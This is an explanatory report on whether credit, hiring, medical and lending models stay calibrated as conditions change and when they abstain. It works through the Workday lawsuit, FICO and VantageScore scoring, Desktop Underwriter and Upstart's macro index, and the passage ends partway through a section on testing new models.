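# AI in high-stakes decisions about people: whether the systems track change and know when not to judge

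## What calibration means when a system judges people

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and insurers use statistical models, and more recently language models, to help decide what happens to individual people. For most of these systems, a developer uses records of past cases to fit a formula that links the facts on file to what happened afterwards, and a customer applies the formula to somebody new. Public argument about these systems has mostly concerned unequal treatment of groups. Two separate questions are whether the number attached to a person means what it appears to mean, which statisticians call calibration, and whether the system can decline to produce a number for a person unlike anybody in the records, which they call abstention.

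Systems that judge people produce different kinds of output in different fields. A credit score ranks borrowers by risk, so a borrower at 720 is a lower risk than one at 640, but neither figure is a probability. Some lenders use models that do estimate the probability of default. Mortgage underwriting software tends to recommend either approving the loan or passing the file to an underwriter. Risk tools for bail hearings place a defendant on a short scale. Hospital software raises an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold, and some insurers use a prediction of how many days a patient will need nursing care. An alert or recommendation is usually based on a number and a cut-off, even if the nurse or loan officer never sees them.

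How directly calibration applies also depends on where the rule came from. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes software that applies a written policy, such as a benefits agency's eligibility rules, from models that copy human judgments, such as automated essay graders, and from rules that a computer derives from outcomes, such as the repayment histories of past borrowers. Calibration applies most directly to rules derived from outcomes, because their predictions can be compared with what happened. A model that imitates recruiters can at best predict what recruiters would have done.

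### Hiring and the Workday litigation

The parties to the best-known lawsuit over hiring software disagree about whether the software recommends anything. Employers use a platform from Workday, a California company, to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. Workday denies the claims and told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

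So far the court has ruled on who can be sued, for what and in what form. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), held that Workday may be liable as an agent of the employers. It found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, and that the rejections in the middle of the night supported the inference that software had made the decision. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the order dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages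 a protected group more than others, regardless of intent.

In May 2025 the same judge, Rita Lin, let applicants aged 40 and over receive notice of the age claim and join it. The District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a lenient standard, close to whether the allegations are plausible, so it did not establish that the tools disadvantage older people. More than 15,000 applicants have joined. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

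In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to dissolve the age group. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer configures the platform differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small site's summary of the filings, adds Workday's argument that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If true, this would weaken the link between the software and the rejections, but it is one party's reading of a disputed record. Lin has set a hearing for March 2027.

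One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting. The District Court lists the tool's possible results as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score". None of these is a probability. "Strong" could mean that the applicant would probably do the job well, that a recruiter would probably want an interview, or only that the résumé and the posting share many words. Nobody can check whether the label is accurate without knowing which of these it means.

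### Matching the number to what happens

For a system that does state probabilities, the check has an exact form. Write Y = 1 if the outcome occurs (the borrower defaults, say) and S for the score. The system is calibrated if, for every value s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

A risk score is calibrated if about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome, about 30% of those given a 30% risk do, and so on. Ranking power, a different measure, depends only on the order of the scores. Its usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores above a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

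A system can do perfectly on order and very badly on calibration. Take a hundred invented borrowers, ten of whom go on to default:

| Stated risk of default | Borrowers | Defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 6% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 8% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every borrower who defaults has a higher risk score than every borrower who repays, so the AUC is 1.0. But the stated risks add up to about three defaults when ten occur, and a lender that refuses anyone above 10% would approve all hundred borrowers. A system that instead gives each of these borrowers a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and it doesn't help a lender choose between them.

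Whether a system needs to be calibrated or only to rank people correctly depends on its use. A clinic that wants to give ten free appointments to its ten sickest patients needs only the ranking. A lender with a fixed limit on risk needs accurate probabilities, as does a judge who hears that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a court date. Alerts usually need calibration too, because whoever set the threshold usually had a level of risk in mind, and the threshold stops matching that level once calibration fails. AUC measures only ranking, so a developer who publishes nothing else leaves out the calibration information that many customers need.

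### What a calibrated number can leave out

Calibration is a property of the whole group of people who share a score. Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default and 100 of them default. The model is calibrated at that score. But suppose half of the applicants have secure jobs and default at a rate of 5%, while the other half are on contracts about to end and default at 15%. The average is still 10%, but a lender who knew about the contracts would have estimated each applicant's risk at either 5% or 15%.

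Comparing scores with outcomes will reveal this only if somebody splits the thousand by the missing fact. Auditors do split scores by race and sex, and a long dispute over bail scores concerns how calibration can conflict with equal error rates across those groups. But auditors can't split by a fact that nobody recorded. There is also no natural place to stop splitting. Each further fact leaves a smaller group with fewer past cases to check against, and a group of one person either defaults or doesn't. Looking for an individual's true risk is therefore probably a mistake, but one can still ask which facts a score is based on and whether an obviously important one is missing.

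Fixed forms make such gaps likely. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver and had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person, because that person was an amputee. The system used rules written by hand, but systems that learn probabilities can have the same problem, because a fact with no field can't affect the result, even if it would be obvious to anyone in the room. The claim about employment gaps in the Workday case is similar. A résumé shows that someone was out of work for a year, but often doesn't show whether the reason was illness, a child or a failed business.

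### Three ways the data go out of date

Even a well-calibrated system has been shown to be calibrated only for particular people at a particular time. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the people or conditions it is now applied to. Three kinds of shift cause different problems and require different fixes.

The mix of people can change while each kind of person behaves as before. This is called covariate shift. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the example of clinical instruments developed on mostly white patients and then used on more varied ones. If X stands for the recorded facts and Y for the outcome, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. A model that gave the right risk for every kind of person would stay calibrated. Real models are right only on average, and that average changes with the mix. In the example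 of the thousand applicants, suppose the share on expiring contracts rises from 50% to 80%. The people with a stated risk of 10% now default at a rate of 13%, although no kind of applicant has become riskier.

The link between facts and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change, which is called conditional shift. If a government lets borrowers skip payments for six months, a clean record over those months is much weaker evidence of who can pay. The old formula may then rank people wrongly as well as give them the wrong numbers, and only new outcomes can show how the facts now relate to repayment. In practice, whether a change counts as conditional shift or a changed mix depends on what the lender recorded. If the applications never mentioned contracts, the move from 10% to 13% would look like a changed link to anyone who had only the recorded facts.

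Then there is the base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome. Suppose defaults rise from 10% to 15% of borrowers and nothing else changes. "Nothing else" has a precise meaning here: defaulters have the same spread of incomes, debts and histories that defaulters had before, and so do repayers, but there are more defaulters. Bayes' rule then gives the exact correction. It works in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and it says that a person's odds of default equal the odds in the population multiplied by a factor for that person's facts. The factor for the facts stays the same. The odds in the population go from 0.10/0.90 to 0.15/0.85, so everyone's odds grow by

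(0.15/0.85) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 1.59.

An applicant with a stated risk of 4% has odds of 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. Multiplying these odds by 1.59 gives about 0.066, or a probability of 6.2%. A lender with a 5% limit approves this applicant but, by its own policy, should have refused. The same is true for everyone with a stated risk between about 3.2% and 5%.

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of applicants. The AUC stays the same, and a lender that monitored only ranking power would see no sign of trouble. The lender can restore calibration without retraining the model by multiplying the predicted odds by 1.59, a simple case of recalibration. But this works only if the lender knows the new base rate and everyone's odds did rise by the same factor. If the extra defaults all came from one collapsing industry, a uniform correction would understate the risk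 for that industry's workers and overstate it for everyone else.

### When to refer a case to someone else

A system can abstain from deciding a case and pass it to a person or another procedure, which is called a referral. The classic account of when a system should abstain is Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked it out for machines that read printed characters.

Suppose a system can either answer a yes-or-no question or refer it to a reviewer. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a referral counts as a loss of 0.1, which covers both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own mistakes. If p is the probability of the likelier answer, giving that answer has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is more than the loss from a referral when p is below 0.9, so the system should refer those cases. For example, at p = 0.85 the expected loss from answering is 0.15, so the system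 should refer the case. At p = 0.95 it is 0.05, so the system should answer.

The two kinds of error in judging people are seldom equally serious. If wrongly approving a loan carries a penalty of 1 and wrongly refusing one a penalty of 0.2, with referral still at 0.1, the same reasoning sends every applicant with a default risk between 10% and 50% to a reviewer. Whoever sets those penalties decides how much a wrongly refused borrower counts, and that choice can't be derived mathematically.

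Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. If all errors are equally serious and the probabilities are calibrated, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the expected selective risk at or below 10%, because each answered case has at most a 10% chance of error.

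All of this depends on p being accurate. If the lender whose base rate has risen applies the 0.9 rule, it automatically approves an applicant with a stated 92% chance of repaying. The true chance is now about 88%, so the case should have gone to a reviewer, but the software cannot detect this from its own output.

People unlike those in the data are a harder problem, because the error can be large and there may be no factor to correct it by. A fitted formula returns a number for any set of inputs, including combinations that never occurred in the data, and many common formulas give more extreme numbers for inputs further from that data. Suppose such a model gives a recent immigrant with an unusual file a 97% chance of repaying when the real figure for people like her is 70%. Chow's rule then computes an expected loss of 0.03 from answering, when the true value is 0.30. If the threshold for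 referral is 0.1, her case is not referred. The rule picks out cases where the evidence is mixed, but it can miss cases with hardly any evidence when the model gives them a confident number. Engineers have therefore added separate tests for unfamiliar inputs, and methods such as conformal prediction that return a set of possible answers.

Someone also needs to follow up when a system abstains. Workday's "unable to score" at least labels a missing judgment, and it works as a referral if recruiters read those applications. But if they start with the "strong" candidates and stop once the post is filled, the label has the same effect on the applicant as a rejection.

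### Outcomes that stay hidden or arrive late

A lender could catch most of these failures by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, but it often sees only some of those outcomes. A bank learns whether an approved borrower repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. Ulichney and Coston give parallel examples from hiring and medicine, where outcomes are known only for applicants who got the job and patients who received a diagnostic test. This is called the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

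Suppose 1,000 people with almost no credit history apply for loans. Loan officers interview them and approve the 200 who make the best impression, and 10 of those (5%) default. Of the other 800, 15% would have defaulted, so the true risk for the whole group is 13%. A model fitted to the bank's records, which don't include the interviews, gives applicants of this kind a 5% risk and passes every calibration check that the records allow. If the bank then drops the interviews and approves all such applicants on the model's estimate, 13% will default instead of the predicted 5%. The error can also run the other way. If a model wrongly rates a group as risky, the bank refuses them and never sees the repayments that would have corrected the model.

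Ulichney and Coston propose a way to estimate, before a system goes into use, how large its errors will be in a new population when the mix of people has changed and some outcomes are missing. In its simplest form the method averages the errors on past cases whose outcome somebody saw, and gives each case the weight

(p_T(X) / p_S(X)) × (1 / π_S(X)).

The first factor measures how much more common people with facts X are in the new (target) population than in the old (source) one. The second corrects for missing outcomes, where π_S(X) is the chance that a person with those facts had an outcome on record. If people with short credit histories were 10% of past applicants and will be 20% of future ones, and the bank approved half of those past applicants, each approved one gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The full method adds a correction that makes the estimate more stable. On the eICU database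 of electronic health records, its estimate came closer to the true error than estimates from methods that correct only for the change in population or only for missing outcomes.

The conditions they state are at least as useful as the estimator. People with the same recorded facts must have had the same risk whether or not anyone saw their outcome. The interviews in the example violate this condition. The link between facts and outcome must also be the same in both populations, so the method offers no protection against conditional shift. As the authors say, the available data can't directly test either of these conditions. Finally, every kind of person must have had some chance of an observed outcome. If a bank refused everybody without a credit file, π_S(X) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. Reweighting past loans can't show how these people would have repaid. Somebody has to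 lend to a few of them and see whether they repay, find another source of evidence, or admit that there is no basis for a score.

Outcomes can also be hidden because they take time to appear. The full result of a three-year loan isn't known for three years, so in a downturn a lender keeps approving people at last year's odds while evidence about this year's odds slowly builds up. Hospitals learn outcomes sooner, within hours or days for an acute illness, but acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient never deteriorates, the record may show a false alarm even if the alert was correct.

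Two questions therefore apply to any system that scores people. The first is whether it tracks change, so that its stated confidence still matches outcomes after the people, the base rate or the meaning of the facts shifts. The second is whether it can withhold judgment on a person its data do not cover, with someone ready to take the case.

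## Credit scores, and the people who have none

In the United States, three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) each keep files on most adults, listing their loans and credit cards, what they owe and which payments they have missed. A general credit score is a number that a company computes from such a file and sells to many lenders. FICO, short for Fair Isaac Corporation, sells the best-known one. Its main rival is VantageScore, which the three bureaus own jointly.

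### What the score promises

FICO promises to rank borrowers correctly by risk, but in a post about what some lenders call "FICO drift", it explains that it did not design the score to give a fixed estimate of that risk. It measures the risk at each score as odds, the number of borrowers who pay satisfactorily for each one who falls at least 90 days behind within a year.

In another post, which denies that scores are "artificially inflated", FICO uses illustrative odds of repayment of 10 to 1 at a score of 660 and 3 to 1 at 620. At those odds, one borrower in 11 (9%) defaults at 660 and one in four at 620. A lender that can bear a default rate of 10% would lend at 660. If a recession halves everyone's odds, the default rate rises to 17% at 660 and 40% at 620. The score still ranks borrowers in the right order, as FICO promised, but the lender's cut-off is now too low.

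Moving the cut-off is the lender's job. FICO tells lenders to track the odds on their own loans and adjust. VantageScore takes the same position: VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023) describes the link between its scores and the probability of default as changing with the economy by design. Both companies point out that a credit file leaves out things that affect repayment, such as unemployment. FICO adds that the file doesn't show whether lenders have begun to accept smaller down payments or longer repayment periods. (The lending company Upstart, by contrast, adjusts its own model to the economy every month.)

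As evidence for its score, FICO reports the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters. The statistic runs from 0, when the score doesn't separate the two groups at all, to 100, when it separates them perfectly. FICO found it very stable over more than six years. Like the AUC, though, it measures only ranking, so its stability isn't evidence that the score stayed calibrated. The division of labour between scorer and lender also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

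### How far the odds drifted

FICO (2021) reported in slides for a Federal Reserve conference on auto lending that repayment odds at a given score had so far improved during the pandemic, despite the recession. The later post on drift places the peak in those odds in the first years after the outbreak, when stimulus payments and lenient lenders kept defaults at historic lows, and describes a return towards pre-pandemic levels as the relief ended. VantageScore found a similar pattern in its own score. People scored in September 2020 and followed for two years defaulted less than people with the same scores in 2017 and 2018, although their default rate had begun to rise.

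All of this comes from companies describing their own products, mostly in charts. There are independent figures for a third score, the Equifax Risk Score. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) follows subprime borrowers, defined as those scoring below 620, in a 5% sample of American credit files. The share of subprime auto debt at least 30 days past due rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. A lender still relying on the 2019 figure would have underestimated delinquency by about a fifth.

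Part of that rise came from people leaving the category. Over the pandemic, the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18%. To see how much this mattered, Driscoll and colleagues gave every borrower their score from the end of 2019 and recomputed the rates for auto loans in the third quarter of 2023:

| Category | Delinquent, current scores | Delinquent, 2019 scores | Share of auto debt, current scores | Share of auto debt, 2019 scores |
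|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Prime | 0.3% | 0.4% | 54.6% | 44.4% |

Multiplying each subprime delinquency rate by the subprime share of auto debt shows that delinquent subprime loans make up about 2.6% of all auto debt with current scores and 2.5% with the old ones. The amount of delinquent debt is nearly the same, but the subprime pool is smaller with current scores. So the people who left the subprime category were mostly better risks than those who stayed, which is what a rising score ought to mean. According to the paper, 10.4% should not be treated as the "true" rate, since the exercise also ignores people whose scores fell.

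The loss of a category's best borrowers doesn't fully explain the rise in delinquency here, though it can worsen the category's average without any change in the risk at each exact score. When Driscoll and colleagues split borrowers into 20-point bands, they found that delinquency had risen most in the lowest bands, which had also lost the most debt.

People whose scores had recently risen were, on average, not quite as safe to lend to as their new scores implied. TransUnion's *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic* looked at those who then took out new loans. Those with personal loans or credit cards fell behind about as often as pre-pandemic borrowers who had scored 25 points lower. For auto loans the gap was 10 points. TransUnion sells lenders extra data for spotting such borrowers, so it has an interest in the finding. If the finding is right, a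 lender that raised its cut-off for everyone to screen out borrowers whose scores had risen temporarily would also turn away borrowers whose scores were accurate.

Lenders also learn about drift late. FICO needs a year of repayments to compute its odds, and VantageScore's comparison took two years. In a post on downturns and natural disasters, FICO therefore advises lenders to also watch early delinquency reports and, after any initial across-the-board change, to adjust for particular groups of borrowers. VantageScore warns that a lender can also overreact and shut off credit to millions of financially healthy people.

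### What forbearance did to the scores

Forbearance is a lender's permission to pause or reduce payments. In March 2020 the CARES Act, the main American pandemic relief law, gave people with federally backed mortgages this option, and many auto and card lenders offered it voluntarily. Many lenders then marked borrowers who had been behind as current, because no payment was due. *Following Borrowers through Forbearance* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that these borrowers' scores rose by 48 points on average. The average score of borrowers who had been up to date before forbearance did not change.

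*What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), by the same New York Fed team, reports that mortgage borrowers who took forbearance gained 14 points on average in the year after March 2020, while those who never took it gained 7. (The blog first gave a wrong figure for the forbearance group and corrected it the same day.) Subprime mortgage borrowers gained 57 points. All of these are Equifax Risk Scores, so they don't measure how far FICO scores moved.

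By March 2021 more than 70% of the borrowers still in forbearance were making no payments, but their credit files showed them as paying. This is conditional shift, because a clean record no longer reliably meant that a borrower was making payments. The New York Fed economists welcomed the protection for borrowers but warned that credit scores might temporarily become worse at telling good borrowers from bad.

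Forbearance shielded the households that used it, but there were too few of them to explain much of the general rise in scores. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that the average household score rose seven points between March and September 2020, from about 712. They attribute the rise mainly to lower credit card utilisation, the share of their card limits that people use. When utilisation fell by 10 percentage points, scores tended to be about 9 points higher. The higher scores therefore mostly reflected debts that people had paid down, though partly with stimulus money that would run out.

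FICO's 2021 slides state that the codes lenders use to report forbearance do not affect its score. VantageScore's models did respond to these codes. In May 2020 VantageScore (2020) acknowledged that some people's scores had changed because so many lenders were using forbearance and deferment codes. It announced that it was altering versions 3.0 and 4.0 to minimise any harm from the codes themselves, but gave no technical details.

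That change protected people who had only accepted help, but it probably also discarded useful information. The 2020 New York Fed post found that borrowers who took mortgage forbearance had an average score of 708 beforehand, compared with 754 for other borrowers, and were far more likely to be already behind on payments. If the code still predicted default after allowing for those differences, ignoring it made the score less accurate. A model builder can defend that choice as fair to borrowers, but lenders then have to detect the risk some other way.

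The problem lasted longer for student loans. The government paused payments on federal student loans from March 2020 to October 2023, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes that paused loans not already in default appeared on credit files as current and in repayment. Missed payments did not reappear on those files until early 2025, so for over a year after the pause ended, a borrower could miss payments and keep a clean record.

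*Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, March 2025) estimated that the return of negative reporting would affect more than nine million borrowers. The national average score barely moved. FICO put it at 715 in February 2025, two points lower than in April 2024. In a March 2026 report, FICO (2026) put it at 714 and attributed the decline to student loans and mortgage delinquencies. But the average can change little even when some people's scores fall sharply. If two people in every hundred lose 100 points each and nobody else's score changes, it falls by only two points. The same 2026 report found that a record 48.1% of people had scores of 750 or above. For the student borrowers who had stopped paying, the lower scores probably reflect their real risk better than their earlier scores did.

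### People without a score

Scoring companies abstain when a person's file has too little information or only old information. They do this by applying a fixed rule about the data, without estimating how uncertain the model is about the person.

In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults had no credit record in 2010. This was the standard figure for ten years, until *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) corrected it to 13.5 million. The original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people removed from the count had a file but no score.

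In December 2020, 7.0 million of 258 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record, according to the corrected method. Another 9.8%, about 25 million people, had a record but no score. Of all adults, 5.9% had a stale record, with no recent activity, and 3.9% had a record with too little payment history. These shares depend on one commercial scoring model's minimum requirements, and a model with looser requirements would leave fewer people without a score.

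To get a FICO score, a file needs at least one account that has been open for six months and some account activity reported within the past six months. FICO says that files containing only collections or public records get no score. VantageScore's requirements are looser. According to a TransUnion product description, it excludes people who have died, files with no accounts, and files where no lender has reported an account and the consumer has made no credit application in the past 24 months. Someone who paid off a car loan a year ago and has used no credit since could therefore have a VantageScore but no FICO score.

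### The dispute over thin and stale files

FICO and VantageScore each accuse the other of drawing the line for who can be scored in the wrong place. VantageScore argues that FICO's requirements shut out people whom a better model could assess. It used machine learning to build separate formulas for people with limited histories, and VantageScore's *4.0 Fact Sheet* (2021) reports a 10% improvement in performance for people whose files had not been updated in six months. The company claims to score about 40 million more people than conventional models do. That is well above the CFPB's figure of 25 million unscored records, and above the total of about 32 million when people with no record are included. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since the CFPB excludes files that look like fragments of another person's record.

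VantageScore has also tried to show that these people resemble ordinary borrowers. PYMNTS's *What 'Unscorable' Consumers Really Look Like* describes a study of 5 million anonymous credit files, to which Experian added economic and demographic data. VantageScore scored every file and checked which ones met the conventional requirements. It concluded that many people whom conventional models leave out are well qualified for credit. But resembling good borrowers in income or education is weaker evidence that someone will repay a loan than having repaid one before.

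FICO replies that the same score would no longer mean the same risk. Its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 3* relaxed the usual requirements and ran the existing formula on stale files. For some consumers with such files, the odds of repayment at a given score differed from everybody else's. FICO's *Why Bureau Data Alone Can't Score More Consumers* covers 28 million people with sparse or old files, and reports that models built only on such data were weak.

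The study on stale files counts against VantageScore less than it appears to, because FICO tested a formula it had never designed for such files, whereas VantageScore built new ones for them. The finding that models built for these files rank borrowers poorly is a more direct challenge. But a score that ranks borrowers poorly can still be calibrated, meaning that its predicted default rates match the actual ones, so lenders might still be able to use it safely.

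Comparing the default rates of newly scored and conventionally scored people with the same score, such as 640, would settle the question. Selective labels make this comparison hard, because outcomes for newly scored people exist only for those whom some lender approved without a FICO score, perhaps based on facts that aren't in the file.

The companies also disagree about how much a score would help these people. FICO's *Truth Squad* quotes a claim that looser requirements would bring lenders 3.4 million potential borrowers, over 2.6 million of whom would qualify for a mortgage. It responds that very few would both qualify and want one. In a later post, FICO says that nobody in one newly scored group reaches 700, even according to VantageScore's own data. This may be a good reason to doubt the mortgage forecasts, but it doesn't show that the scores are inaccurate. An accurate low score still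 gives a lender a basis for offering a smaller loan or a higher rate.

### Desktop Underwriter and the "Out of Scope" file

Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, provides software called Desktop Underwriter (DU) that gives lenders a recommendation on the whole mortgage application. DU weighs the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income, among other factors, to judge the risk of serious delinquency, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021). Lenders who don't use DU must assess the same factors by hand, which is called manual underwriting.

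Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) lists four recommendations that DU can return: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution and Out of Scope. An Approve/Eligible loan passes on both credit risk and Fannie Mae's other conditions. An Approve/Ineligible loan passes on credit risk but breaks a product rule or has a combination of features that Fannie Mae doesn't currently want to buy. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the lender has to work out whether the reason for the ineligibility adds to the credit risk.

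"Refer with Caution" is an unfavourable judgment, although it sounds like an abstention. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019), it means that the risk of serious delinquency is higher than for approved loans and is not acceptable for a loan underwritten through DU. If the data were accurate, the lender can't sell the mortgage to Fannie Mae as a DU loan.

"Out of Scope" is the real abstention. It means that the software isn't built to assess that kind of application, and it is neither an approval nor a finding of high risk. Fannie Mae allows only two ways of assessing a loan, so the remaining option is manual underwriting, in which a person at the lender reviews the evidence and decides. The applicant gets that review only if the lender offers it. Windsor Mortgage (2024), for example, runs a programme for large loans that does not allow Out of Scope recommendations, so it excludes applicants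 DU can't assess as well as those DU rates too risky.

When DU approves a loan, the Selling Guide still requires the lender to look for unfavourable or contradictory information that DU didn't analyse, and to act on it even if that means departing from DU's recommendation. One example it gives is a foreclosure that appears in the credit report but that DU failed to detect.

### What bank supervisors now expect

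If lenders have to supply the calibration, it matters whether anybody checks that they do. According to FICO's post on score inflation, federal guidance from 2011 required lenders to validate their models every year. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new document is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

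The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises new guidance that treats monitoring as part of good practice, along with checks on whether a model is conceptually sound and "outcomes analyses", which compare a model's output with what actually happened. The guidance also discusses how banks should validate products they buy from outside vendors, which would include purchased credit scores. The OCC withdrew several older documents at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

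But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A bank that never compares its credit scores with its own defaults would not violate the guidance, though it may lose money on bad loans. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the earlier guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

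The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. It therefore covers a statistical model fitted to past repayments, but not a language model that reads loan applications. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

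## Upstart's lending model and its adjustment to the economy

FICO leaves each lender to work out how much risk a score carries in a given year. Upstart, a Californian company founded in 2012, includes that adjustment in its lending model. People apply online, mostly for personal loans without collateral. Upstart's software estimates each applicant's risk and prices the loan, and one of more than 100 partner banks and credit unions lends the money. Girouard (2022), writing as Upstart's chief executive in the post *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model*, explains that the partners usually keep the loans to lower-risk borrowers, while institutional investors buy many of the others.

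There is fairly good evidence that Upstart's model ranks borrowers better than a credit score does. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) found that it predicted missed payments more accurately, partly because it also uses education and job history. A traditional model would have refused about 60% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 who got a loan through Upstart. The study is not fully independent, since it used Upstart's own records and Carmichael is an Upstart employee.

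They also found that, among Upstart's funded loans, credit scores below 700 had no relationship with default. This is probably due in part to selection, since Upstart lends to someone with a score of 600 only if other facts look good, so the low scorers it funds should be safer than most people with their score. These results are about how well the model ranks borrowers by risk and don't show that it is calibrated.

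### Separating the borrower from the economy

Many credit models predict a single outcome, such as whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within a year. Upstart (2026) describes a model that predicts a borrower's payment status in every month of the loan, including the chance of moving from one status to the next, such as from up to date to one payment behind. Defaults on Upstart's loans come three to five months after the first missed payment, so a model that tracks the earlier steps can detect repayment problems months before the defaults occur.

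The model also includes the calendar date as a variable. It predicts the chance that a borrower will default in a given month of the loan, based on the borrower's recorded facts and the date. Changing only the date shows how the prediction for the same borrower, at the same stage of the loan, differs with the economy. If the prediction is 0.4% for a normal month and 0.6% for the current one, the economy has multiplied the predicted risk by 1.5.

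That reading depends on x being complete, because the date will pick up any change over time that the recorded facts miss. Suppose a rival lender attracts Upstart's safest applicants, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from those who remain. Defaults would rise among people who look the same on paper, and the model would attribute the rise to the economy. Upstart responds that it uses thousands of variables, which should leave less for the date to absorb, but outsiders can't check how much is left. The mistake might do little harm to pricing, because the predicted default rate could still be right for the people who apply. It would matter more to anyone using the result to measure the economy.

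### The Upstart Macro Index

Upstart publishes a simplified version of this adjustment every month as the Upstart Macro Index. A reading of 1.0 means that defaults match the company's long-run baseline. On November 3, 2026, the index stood at 1.53, meaning Upstart estimated that the economy was raising defaults 53% above that baseline. At that level, borrowers who would default at a rate of 8% in a normal economy would default at about 12%. Upstart (2026) reported a slightly lower reading of 1.49 on December 3.

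When the index rises, Upstart raises its predicted losses, so new applicants face higher interest rates and more refusals. It can't adjust loans it has already priced. Suppose it prices the same group at an index of 1.2, expecting 9.6% to default. If the index then moves to 1.5 and stays there, 12% will default, which is 25% more than expected (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). The investors who hold those loans bear the loss, even if the model ranked the borrowers well.

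Upstart (2026) describes 1.0 as the value it would expect in a normal economy, but the index has been above that for nearly five years, since early 2022, and reached 1.68 in 2024. It is probably better to treat 1.0 as a fixed reference point and look at the ratio between two readings, as in the example.

A single index also doesn't show differences between borrowers. On the November 2025 earnings call, finance chief Sanjay Datta said the figure was around 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and quite a bit higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid 700s (Upstart, *UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). If the underlying model adjusts for each group separately, it avoids the main weakness of multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor.

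### A faster test of new models

A lender that makes three-year loans would normally wait three years to find out whether a new model was right about the whole life of a loan. The first six months of results can mislead, because a model may be too pessimistic about the early months and too optimistic about the later ones. It would then look safe at first, even though later losses would be higher than it predicted.

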